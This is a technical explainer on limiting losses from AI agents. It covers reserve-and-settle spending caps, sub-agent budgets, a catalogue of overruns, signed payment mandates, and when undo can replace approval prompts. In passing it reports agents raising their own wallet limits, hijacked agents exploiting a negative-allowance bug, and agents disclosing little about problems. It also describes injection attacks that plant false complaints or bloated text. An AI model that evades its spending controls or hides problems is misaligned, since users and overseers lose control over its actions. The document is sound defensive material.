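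An attacker may find it easier to write a false complaint than an instruction to steal something. "Your booking was wrong, please fix it" looks like ordinary feedback, and an agent with a full set of cancellation tools can do a lot of harm. The harness should therefore treat an undo tool like any other tool that changes things. It can save the current files before a rollback so that the user can restore them, and hold a cancellation in the outbox when a delay would do little harm. If cancelling is expensive or final, a complaint in the agent's inbox shouldn't be enough to authorise it.

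## Spending caps and per-task budgets

When no compensating action can recover the money, as with a non-refundable ticket, a spending cap can still limit the loss.

### Three things to cap

- *Money paid to others.* The assistant buys toner, tickets and subscriptions, and the bank, card issuer or wallet can refuse the payment.
- *The cost of running the agent.* Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, for what the model reads and writes. The provider or the harness can refuse the next model call.
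- *Counts.* The harness can limit how many e-mails the agent sends, records it deletes or files it shares.

A cap on one type of cost or action does little to limit the others. An agent with a $5 cap on model costs can still buy a $400 ticket, because the purchase takes only a short tool call. Caps on actions should count effects instead of tool calls, since one call can delete 10,000 records or send a message to 500 people.

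A hard limit blocks further use, while an alert only notifies someone. Suppose an agent stuck in a loop spends $60 an hour and passes its $100 alert at 1 a.m. By the time the user wakes at seven, the agent has spent another $360. An alert set below a hard limit is still useful, because it gives the user time to raise the limit before work stops.

A setting called a "budget" may be either kind, so a developer should test it with a very small amount before relying on it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists several limits that providers enforce on their own servers. OpenAI can cap the length of each answer, Anthropic offers spending limits for a workspace, and Amazon's cloud service can revoke access when an account crosses its budget. Code on the user's side can't bypass these limits, but the limits can't give each agent in a session its own budget or cover two providers together. Khan therefore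 recommends using them as an outer limit, with the harness enforcing smaller budgets inside it.

### Reserve, act, settle, release

An agent that makes calls in parallel can exceed its spending cap even if the balance is checked before each call. Suppose $10 is left and two calls start together. Both checks correctly show $10, so both calls go ahead. Each call spends $8, for a total of $16.

Banks avoid this by reserving money when they authorise a card payment, and a harness can do the same.

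1. *Quote.* The harness works out the most the call could cost. For a model call, this is the price of the input plus the price of the longest answer the harness allows.
2. *Reserve.* In one indivisible step, the harness checks that the free balance covers the quote and subtracts it. If the balance is too low, it refuses the call.
3. *Act.* The call runs.
4. *Settle.* The harness records the actual cost.
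5. *Release.* It returns the rest of the reservation to the free balance.

In the example, the first call reserves $8, which leaves $2, so the second call has to wait. If the first call costs only $5, the harness releases $3 and the free balance rises to $5.

The cap always equals the money spent plus the money reserved plus the free balance. The harness keeps the free balance from falling below zero, and no call can cost more than the amount reserved for it, so total spending stays within the cap however many calls run at once. If the harness only checks the balance without reserving money, *n* parallel calls that each cost up to *q* can exceed the cap by as much as (*n* − 1) × *q*.

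Khan demonstrated the difference with three sub-agents sharing a cap of 60 units, each unit a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent made one call costing 23 units. When the program checked the balance without reserving, the three calls cost 69 units in each of the 30 runs. When it reserved first, none of the 30 runs exceeded the cap. Khan used a setting that makes the model's answers nearly identical each time, so the 30 runs are closer to one demonstration repeated than to 30 separate tests.

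Khan also tried five existing ways to limit agents on a task that kept retrying, with a cap of two cents. All five exceeded the cap in every one of 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps, which doesn't limit the cost of a step. The other two tracked costs but checked them only after a call returned, so they allowed one call too many. Khan's own software reserved the money before each call and never exceeded the cap, but neither did a four-line counter when a single agent used it. The protection comes from reserving the money, and a developer can add that step to almost any harness.

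The main drawback is that reservations tie up money the agent doesn't spend. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. In one trial with 40 tasks and a five-cent cap, it allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although the agent had spent only about four cents. Counting tokens exactly brought the reservations close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

A reservation can also be too small. With some models, the provider bills for hidden reasoning that the limit on answer length doesn't cover, so a call can cost more than its quote. Khan recommends limiting those models mainly through the provider's own controls on reasoning. For a purchase, the quote has to include tax, delivery and currency conversion. If the connection drops before the harness receives the actual cost, the harness should keep the whole reservation until it does.

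### Splitting a budget among sub-agents

If an assistant has $30 for a task and starts five sub-agents with a fresh $30 each, total spending can reach $180. To keep the total at $30, the harness has to deduct each sub-agent's allowance from the assistant's own budget.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that splits budgets between agents. When one agent hands work to another, the library moves the allowance from the first agent's budget to the second's. The budget can cover tokens, tool calls and dollars, and a sub-agent must have a limit on anything its parent has a limit on.

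Version 0.0.3 of Concordat had a bug that allowed negative amounts. An agent with $10 could give a sub-agent −$100 and end up with $110, because subtracting a negative number adds to the balance. In a program that let the model choose the amount, a hijacked agent could have used this to raise its own limit. That version also kept running after the dollar budget had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults. Concordat still has no built-in model prices, so its dollar limit works only if the developer's program records each cost correctly.

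Splitting a spending cap equally can leave every sub-agent with too little. When Khan split a cap of 60 units among three sub-agents, each got 20 but needed to reserve 31, so none could start. With a cap of 100, each got 33 and all three finished, spending 69 units in total.

A shared pool avoids this problem, but one sub-agent can use most of it. In another of Khan's trials, four sub-agents drew on the same pool and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. A harness can combine the two methods by giving each sub-agent a maximum share of a common pool, so that a hijacked sub-agent can't use up the whole pool.

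### How much an agent can lose under a cap

If each of *n* tasks has a cap of *B*, the agent can lose at most *n* × *B*. Forty tasks a day capped at $50 each therefore allow a daily loss of up to $2,000. Adding a shared cap of $200 a day limits the daily loss to $200.

The shared cap matters even more if outsiders can start tasks. If an assistant opens a new task for every incoming e-mail, an attacker controls *n*. A hundred e-mails would expose $5,000, even if no task went over its limit.

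The period a cap covers matters too. If a $200 daily cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend $200 just before midnight and $200 just after. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period prevents this, but a hijack that nobody notices for a week can still cost $1,400. A monthly cap can limit that loss.

A cap limits the amount lost but doesn't make a loss less likely. If each of the forty tasks had a 1% chance of losing the full $50, the average loss would be $20 a day. But losses from an attack tend to happen together, because one malicious page that the agent reads in every task can hijack all forty. The user should therefore base the shared cap on how much they could afford to lose at once, not on the average loss.

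A low cap has a cost too, because it blocks purchases the user wants. Suppose legitimate spending per task follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, each refusal costs the user *r* in time and delay, and there is a chance *p* that a task goes wrong and spends the whole cap *B*. The expected cost per task is roughly

*p* × *B* + *r* × e^(−*B*/*m*),

which is lowest at *B* = *m* × ln(*r* / *pm*), provided *r* is larger than *pm*. With average spending of $20, a refusal cost of $5 and one bad task in 1,000, the best cap is about $110, and it blocks one legitimate task in 250. If one task in 100 goes bad, the best cap falls to about $64 and blocks one in 25. Real purchases won't follow this curve closely, but the example shows that a tenfold rise in risk may justify cutting the cap by less than half.

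Caps on money don't prevent harm that costs little to cause. Sending a stranger the user's bank statements takes a fraction of a cent in model costs, and a limit of 50 e-mails a day would also allow it. Nor does having money left in a budget mean that the agent may spend it on anything. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) includes the rule that a budget does not authorise the operation it measures. The harness has to check separately whether the agent may pay a particular shop or write to a particular person.

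Like the other safeguards, a cap has to be outside the agent's control. *I-HITL* (2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, found that agents could raise the spending limits on their own wallets.

### The 63 recorded overruns

In June 2026, Khan published a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents ran up unexpected model costs. Khan searched the issue trackers of established open-source agent projects on GitHub that offered a budget setting or had a complaint about runaway costs. Using terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop", Khan found 167 candidates and kept 110, from 21 projects. In 63 of these, users had reported an overrun. In most of the other 47, maintainers acknowledged a missing safeguard or users asked for one.

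Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight causes:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Prompts or conversations that kept growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| Missing or broken budget settings | 12 |
| Work handed to several sub-agents | 11 |
| Provider settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

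These counts are rough. A second person sorted the same entries and agreed only moderately with Khan on the causes. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more closely on whether an entry was a confirmed overrun, an acknowledged gap or a request.

The losses in the catalogue are modest. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. The largest loss, about $2,150, accounts for most of the total. Companies with larger losses may be less likely to describe them in a public issue tracker.

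Khan looked for projects with cost problems, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 other agent projects chosen by popularity, without any search for budget terms. Twelve had similar complaints, though only one person classified them.

Every overrun in the catalogue cost a user money. Like the reports of file misuse, the catalogue leaves out the successes, in this case overruns that were prevented, but it does show that fast repairs don't protect the first person affected. Maintainers fixed several of the faults within a day or two of the report, after someone had already been billed.

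A cap would have limited the loss from any of the eight causes but would have fixed few of the underlying faults. For example, an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool will still fail when its budget runs out.

### Text that makes an agent waste tokens

Attackers can cause overruns by planting long text in what an agent reads. A model normally processes the whole conversation again on every call, so the text adds to the bill each time. If an agent reads a 30,000-token page with 20 calls still to make, the page adds 600,000 tokens of input, though providers often charge less for repeated text. The agent may still finish its task, so the user may not notice until the bill arrives.

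*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a defence against such attacks. A trusted program divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each a single token budget, based on harmless runs of similar tasks. Retrying or renaming a subtask doesn't give it a new budget.

Every model call goes through the reservation steps above, but after settling the cost, the harness also checks the result before passing it to the agent. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the agent can draw on a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the total budget and allows at most three attempts per task.

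Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated tasks, most of them customer service. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no budgets. The table shows the strongest version of each attack, using the model Qwen3.8-Flash.

| Attack | Average tokens without budgets | Average tokens with budgets | Change in task success with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
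| Up to four long texts that stay in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down 14 points |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up 5 points |

The budgets worked best against the large tool result, where they cut token use by 77%. With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the cut was about 74%.

With the long texts, the budgets reduced the bill by 23%, but task success fell from 57% to 43%. Any hard limit has this weakness, because an attacker who can't run up the user's costs may still be able to use up the budget and stop the work.

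Averaged over all attack strengths, the agent completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and between 21% and 31% without it. If a developer copied only the budgets, the agent would therefore fail to complete most tasks under attack.

The false timeouts are a weak test of how well a cap limits endless loops. The attacker sent at most four per task, so there was little waste to prevent. A cap would probably save far more if the errors never stopped.

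The design also needs a list of subtasks written in advance and a trusted way to check that each one is complete. A customer-service system can often provide both, but an office assistant that answers whatever arrives in the mail often can't. It can still use an overall token cap.

A single user has little money at stake. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, even the 912,800-token task costs less than $3. The defence matters more to a company that runs thousands of such tasks a day.

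### Agent cards and signed mandates

The harness can only count payments that pass through it. If the agent knows the user's card number, it can type the number into a website, and the payment may look like any other form submission. The card issuer sees every charge, so it is better placed to enforce a limit. The simplest arrangement is to give the agent its own virtual card with a low limit, which also caps the loss if a thief obtains the number.

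A signed mandate adds more conditions. It is a digital document in which the user states what the agent may buy or pay, and a digital signature reveals any later change. Google's AP2 uses mandates for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the process:

1. *Set the limits.* The agent drafts an open mandate, which states the limits but not yet the exact purchase. The user approves it on a trusted screen that no language model controls.
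2. *Choose the goods.* The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
3. *Request payment.* The agent signs a closed mandate for that basket and presents it together with the user's open mandate.
4. *Check.* The merchant checks the basket against the user's limits. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment, as does the card network where one is involved. Both checks must run in ordinary code, even if the company also uses a language model.

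The payment part can contain these limits, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*:

| Limit | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|
| Amount range | This payment is between the minimum and the maximum, in the right currency |
| Total budget | This payment plus all earlier ones does not exceed the maximum |
| Merchant | The payee is on the user's list |
| Frequency | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within the limit |
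| Payment date | The date falls within the permitted period |
| Expiry | The mandate is still valid |

In one example from the AP2 specification, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 at a single merchant within one hour, and the agent pays $199. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish, so that a hijacked agent has less time to misuse a mandate.

AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, and its example of a total budget also appears to be in dollars. A developer who confuses the two units could set a limit a hundred times too high.

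The total budget also needs the reservation step. Under AP2's rule, the verifier adds a payment to the running total after approving it. If the verifier checks two simultaneous requests before adding either to the total, together they could exceed the budget, as the two $8 calls did.

AP2 also forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. This stops an honest agent from using one permission for several purchases, but a hijacked agent can ignore the rule. The companies that check mandates therefore need to keep their own list of used mandates, as with other one-time approvals.

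The user also has to read the limits before signing, because the agent drafts them. A hijacked agent could request a $2,000 limit for a task that needs $200. One mandate can replace many payment prompts, but approving it carelessly can cost the user more than carelessly approving any single payment.

Mastercard has released a similar specification, Verifiable Intent, as open source and plans to support it in Agent Pay, its service for agent purchases. Visa has its own programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce. These schemes are still developing. According to AP2, core work on the protocol will continue in the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

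### Purchases that meet every limit

Suppose the user signs a mandate for one purchase of up to $120 from an approved office shop before Friday, and the agent buys $118 of toner for the wrong printer. Every payment check succeeds because the amount, merchant, frequency and date all comply with the mandate.

The user could prevent this by listing the exact product. Verifiable Intent, for example, can restrict which items the agent may buy. But people often ask an agent to shop because they don't know which product they need. According to a copy of the project's introduction on Ecosyste.ms, software can enforce numerical limits, while descriptive fields only provide context. A verifier can reject a printer that costs $10 too much, but it can't check whether the printer is "quiet enough for a small office".

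A dishonest seller can use this gap without hijacking the agent. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeated charges and quotes above the list price made up 79% of the scam events. Both can fit within a cap. For example, an agent that pays $9 twice for the same report has spent only $18 of a $50 budget.

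The benchmark's developers, who work for the company BlockRun, designed the sellers, so the results don't show how often agents meet such traps in real shops. The results do suggest that the choice of model matters, because three of the 12 models passed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error.

A harness could avoid many of these traps by comparing each charge with its log to find repeats and each quote with the seller's published price. An order for the wrong toner would pass both checks, so the user's best chance of avoiding the loss is to notice the mistake during a hold or while the shop still accepts returns.

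## How many confirmations can be dropped

When the assistant is about to order toner, the harness can request the user's approval first or place the order under a hold that lets the user cancel it. Approval takes a little of the user's time on every order. A hold requires nothing from the user when the order is right, but a wrong order goes through unless someone catches it.

### The cost of asking and the cost of acting

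For one kind of action, let

- *p* be the chance that the action is wrong
- *L* be the loss if a wrong action stands
- *h* be the cost of asking
- *m* be the share of wrong actions that the user approves anyway
- *d* be the chance that someone catches an error and reverses it in time
- *u* be the cost of reversing it.

The average loss per action is *h* + *p* × *m* × *L* if the agent asks first, and *p* × ((1 − *d*) × *L* + *d* × *u*) if it acts without asking.

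Suppose one action in 100 is wrong, and a wrong action costs $200 unless it is reversed. Asking for approval costs $0.25, which is 30 seconds of the user's time at $30 an hour, and the user approves half of the wrong actions. If the agent acts without asking, someone reverses 60% of the errors in time, at $5 each. Asking first then costs an average of $1.25 per action, compared with $0.83 for acting without asking. The table changes one assumption at a time.

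| Assumption changed | Asking | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | $0.83 |
| Nobody can reverse an error | $1.25 | $2.00 |
| The user approves only 10% of wrong actions | $0.45 | $0.83 |
| The user approves 86% of wrong actions | $1.97 | $0.83 |
| A wrong action costs $20 | $0.35 | $0.11 |
| A wrong action costs $20,000 | $100.25 | $80.03 |

Acting is cheaper when *d* is greater than

((1 − *m*) × *L* − *h*/*p*) / (*L* − *u*),

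which is 38% in the example. When the loss is very large, the time spent on prompts hardly matters, and this threshold approaches 1 − *m*. The choice then depends on whether people catch more errors afterwards than they refuse beforehand. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones. With that value of *m*, acting would be cheaper if people reversed just over 1% of errors. But a user who approves prompts without reading them probably ignores undo notices too, so a high *m* is a reason to expect a low *d*.

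The harness can also ask for approval first and keep the undo option. If *d* stays at 60%, this costs about $0.67 per action in the example, less than either method alone. But someone who missed an error in the prompt may well miss it again in the notice. If users catch fewer than about 43% of the errors they have already approved, the extra prompt costs more than it saves.

To decide whether to drop a prompt, a developer needs to know how much it still saves when undo is available. In the example, the prompt prevents an average loss of $1.00 without undo and about $0.42 with it. Without undo, the prompt is worth showing if a wrong action would cost more than $50. An undo option that reverses 60% of errors raises this threshold to about $118, and one that reverses 95% raises it to about $905.

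### What the formulas leave out

Users sometimes refuse correct actions. If a user refuses 2% of them and each refusal costs $5 in lost work, this adds about $0.10 to the cost of asking. The estimated cost of acting is also too low, because it omits the time users spend reading notices to catch errors. A user who catches 60% of errors must read at least 60% of the notices. If reading one takes as long as answering a prompt, this adds $0.15 and brings the cost of acting to $0.98.

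Actions get harder to reverse with time. Patil and colleagues point out that when feedback on an agent's action comes late, the system may already have built further work on the mistake. A wrong total in the budget sheet is easy to correct within five minutes, but much harder once six replies have quoted it.

The loss *L* may also fall on someone other than the user. Shi and DiFranzo give the examples of an agent changing a colleague's work and cancelling another passenger's travel. The user can't consent to those risks on the other person's behalf. The other passenger may not receive a notice or know whom to ask for a correction, so *d* could be close to zero for them even if the user has a good undo button. Of the 63 public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only one clearly showed how someone could challenge an agent's action. A harness that weighs only the user's interests will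 therefore ask too rarely about actions that affect other people.

Averages also hide rare disasters. If one wrong action in 1,000 costs $500,000 and can't be reversed, asking costs an average of $3.75 per action and acting costs $5.83. Asking becomes the better choice, even though the other 999 errors are the same as before. A user who couldn't survive a $500,000 loss has even more reason to ask. Calculating the costs separately for each kind of action keeps the disaster from being hidden in an average for "sending files".

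Averages are even more misleading when there is an attacker. A *d* of 60% could mean that people reverse 75% of errors in four-fifths of the agent's actions and none in the remaining fifth. The agent's own mistakes fall into both groups, but an attacker who knows the system will choose actions from the second. When judging protection against prompt injection, a developer should use the lowest *d* of any harmful action the agent can take. For example, better snapshots of the budget sheet won't help if the agent can upload it to a stranger's website.

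### A day of 200 actions

The table applies this reasoning to an invented working day for the office assistant. It assumes that the assistant can't bypass the safeguards, for instance by sending mail through a shell.

| Actions | Number | Safeguard | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox, open ordinary files and read web pages | 90 | A sandbox that limits websites and contains no stored passwords | 0 |
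| Edit files, move e-mails and delete files | 50 | Snapshots, and a trash folder that the agent can't empty | 0 |
| Send replies without attachments to approved contacts | 36 | An undo window that pauses while the user is away | 0 |
| Post in the team chat | 8 | The same undo window | 0 |
| Place orders and bookings that the user can cancel | 4 | A hold before purchase and a shared spending cap | 0 |
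| Make paid database look-ups | 5 | A spending cap | 0 |
| Send e-mails with attachments or to new recipients | 4 | Approval | 4 |
| Share a folder through a public link | 1 | Approval | 1 |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | 1 | Approval | 1 |
| Read a stored password | 1 | Approval | 1 |

A harness that required approval for everything except the 90 ordinary reads would show 110 prompts. Snapshots and the trash folder replace 50 of these, the undo window 44, and the payment safeguards only 9, which leaves 7 prompts, a reduction of 94%. The payment safeguards may still prevent the largest financial losses, so the number of prompts a mechanism replaces is a poor measure of its value.

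The result depends heavily on the mix of actions. If the assistant had no outbox, the 44 replies and chat posts would need approval again, bringing the total to 51 prompts. An assistant that sent contracts to new customers all day would still need most of its prompts, even with every safeguard in the table.

Dropping 103 prompts saves about 52 minutes at 30 seconds each. The user still has to check 48 notices for the replies, chat posts and orders, which would take 24 minutes at the same speed, and review 50 file changes. Much of the benefit is that the user can do this in two or three sittings while the agent keeps working. A user who never looks at the notices saves the full 52 minutes, but the undo window then gives them no protection.

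The seven remaining prompts may also get more attention than they would among 110. In Anthropic's test, refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If fatigue caused the whole decline, a user who saw only a few prompts would stop more than three times as many harmful actions as one who had seen fifty. Even 17% is low, so an attachment to an unknown address also needs an automatic check for secrets.

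If the harness approved everyone who had written to the user, an attacker could get onto the list of approved contacts by sending the malicious e-mail. The user should choose the contacts, or take them from a company directory that the agent can't edit. Even then, a hijacked agent could send one colleague's private message to another, and the user could stop it only by noticing it during the undo window.

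Three of the seven prompts can be dropped if the assistant works differently. Patil and colleagues suggest giving the model a symbolic credential, such as a dummy key, so that it never sees the real one. The harness can add the real password when it contacts the service, so the user no longer has to approve reading it. The assistant can also buy a refundable fare instead of the non-refundable ticket if the price difference is small, and share the folder with named colleagues instead of through a public link. That leaves four prompts, all for e-mails that have attachments or go to new recipients.

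### Whether recoverability makes people and agents less careful

People who feel better protected sometimes take more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. An undo option could likewise lead the user to put off checking and the agent to try things it would otherwise have asked about.

In the first example, acting remains better than asking until the agent's error rate rises from 1% to about 1.5%, or the share of errors reversed falls from 60% to 38%. A modest change in behaviour could cause either.

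*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* provides some evidence that agents act more readily when an action is reversible, which is sensible if the user can easily undo the result. But the agents disclosed little about problems, so the user has to find them without help.

YoloFS had a more encouraging effect. In Zhong and colleagues' test, Claude Code used it to reverse most of the hidden damage. But the agent got both a list of each command's changes and the ability to undo them, so the test can't show how Claude would have behaved if it had known only that its changes were reversible.

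An agent that assumes nothing is at stake could be more dangerous than one that relies on undo. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if they are probably in a simulation or a test. Developers should be similarly careful about what they tell an agent through its harness. "You can restore files in this folder" is accurate and useful, but "everything here is reversible" is false if the agent can also read passwords or reach the network.

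Approval prompts can make users careless, as undo can. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes the related problem of automation bias, in which people trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well.

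Automation bias could also affect undo notices. After a month of correct replies, many users will stop opening the notices. Their losses can still fall if the agent improves. In the example, if the agent's error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, the average cost of acting falls from $0.83 to $0.20 even if the user stops checking altogether. But a lower error rate doesn't make up for unread notices when an attacker gets through, because the attacker's action is harmful no matter how rarely the agent makes honest mistakes.

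An organisation can try to measure how carefully its users review an agent's actions. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change those actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate or a short response time may mean they are approving without thinking. Both measures are ambiguous, because people also rarely reject a good agent's actions.

Planted errors give a clearer answer. The harness could occasionally add a wrong message to the outbox, block it from being sent, and record whether the user cancels it. If a group of users cancelled 60 out of 100 planted messages, the estimate of *d* would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. Planting errors in approval prompts would give an estimate of *m*, so the organisation could replace the invented numbers above with its own. It would have to tell users about the tests, which might make them more careful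 for a while.

### What official guidance asks for

#### OpenAI

OpenAI tells its models to agree with the user on a "scope of autonomy", which sets what the model may do, what it may spend, and when it must stop to ask. It recommends recording this in a form that software can enforce, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the deadline. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and one confirmation covers the flights, hotel and transfers.

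Within that scope, OpenAI wants models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, back up the current state before an irreversible step, and try a dry run first. OpenAI thus accepts recovery as a substitute for many separate approvals, but not for the first one. When a user asks for an e-mail clean-up, the recommended response proposes archiving old promotions instead of deleting them, so that the user can get them back, but still asks whether that sounds good.

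OpenAI also prefers actions the assistant can reverse over those the user has to reverse. This saves the user work after an honest mistake but doesn't help if the assistant has been hijacked. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the document, which is another reason to have the harness enforce the limits.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, asks Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause or stop. The reasons given are that doing nothing is rarely harmful and that the ability to stop a model is an important safety mechanism. The document also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which is an argument against asking for approval of every action. These principles don't settle whether undo can replace approval. Stopping can leave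 a task half finished, for example with a flight paid for and no hotel booked, so the harness needs a recovery plan as well as a stop button.

In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Anthropic says people should keep control, particularly before high-stakes decisions. Its example is an agent that finds a company is overspending on software and could start cancelling subscriptions. The company could often resubscribe, so the case for asking first depends on the stakes as well as on whether the action is reversible. Cancelling the payroll software the day before payday could do serious harm even if the account were restored a week later.

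In that framework, Claude Code can read files without asking but needs approval before it changes code or systems, and users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. Its newer auto mode relies more on being able to undo edits inside the project folder.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that screen job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. They don't have to approve every action, but two people must confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. An undo option could therefore help an organisation comply, but only if reversal works in practice. Withdrawing a rejection e-mail doesn't help an applicant if the job has gone to someone else.

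Answering office mail and ordering toner wouldn't normally make an assistant high-risk, but the same assistant could come under Article 14 if its user asked it to rank job applications.

#### Singapore

IMDA gives the most detailed advice on which actions need approval. It asks organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, which can include high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour and irreversible actions. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, the last two examples would require approval for 58 of the 200 actions in the assistant's day (48 messages and 10 payments), before counting the public link and the password.

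Other parts of the framework support a less literal reading. IMDA suggests that users could set their own limits, such as requiring approval only for purchases above a certain amount. One of its case studies is a payroll agent built by the company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director gives one approval for the whole payroll, which sets the records the agent can use and the most it can transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

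The framework also includes Dayos, a business automation software company that relies on recovery. Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, low severity and "fully reversible" | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts once the requester confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
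| 30%, moderate severity and partly reversible | Corrections to links between systems | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 10%, high severity and hard to reverse | Security changes, releases to live systems | People do the work |

For the largest group, later audits have replaced an engineer's approval, so IMDA's guidance does allow recovery to replace approval. But the requester still confirms each action, which wouldn't stop an impostor asking for someone else's password. The label "fully reversible" also overstates what can be undone. Dayos can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but it can't make someone forget a file they have already read. An audit that covers only a sample may also miss the mistake. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate, so it can't show how well the audits work.

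IMDA's advice conflicts most directly with undo windows when nobody is available. It recommends denying an action by default if human supervisors can't be reached, whereas an ordinary undo window sends the message when the time runs out. Pausing the timer while the user is away removes much of the conflict, since no message is sent until the user has had a chance to cancel it. But a user who is at their desk and ignores the notice still hasn't approved anything, so an organisation following IMDA's list strictly would have to hold messages as drafts until someone releases them.
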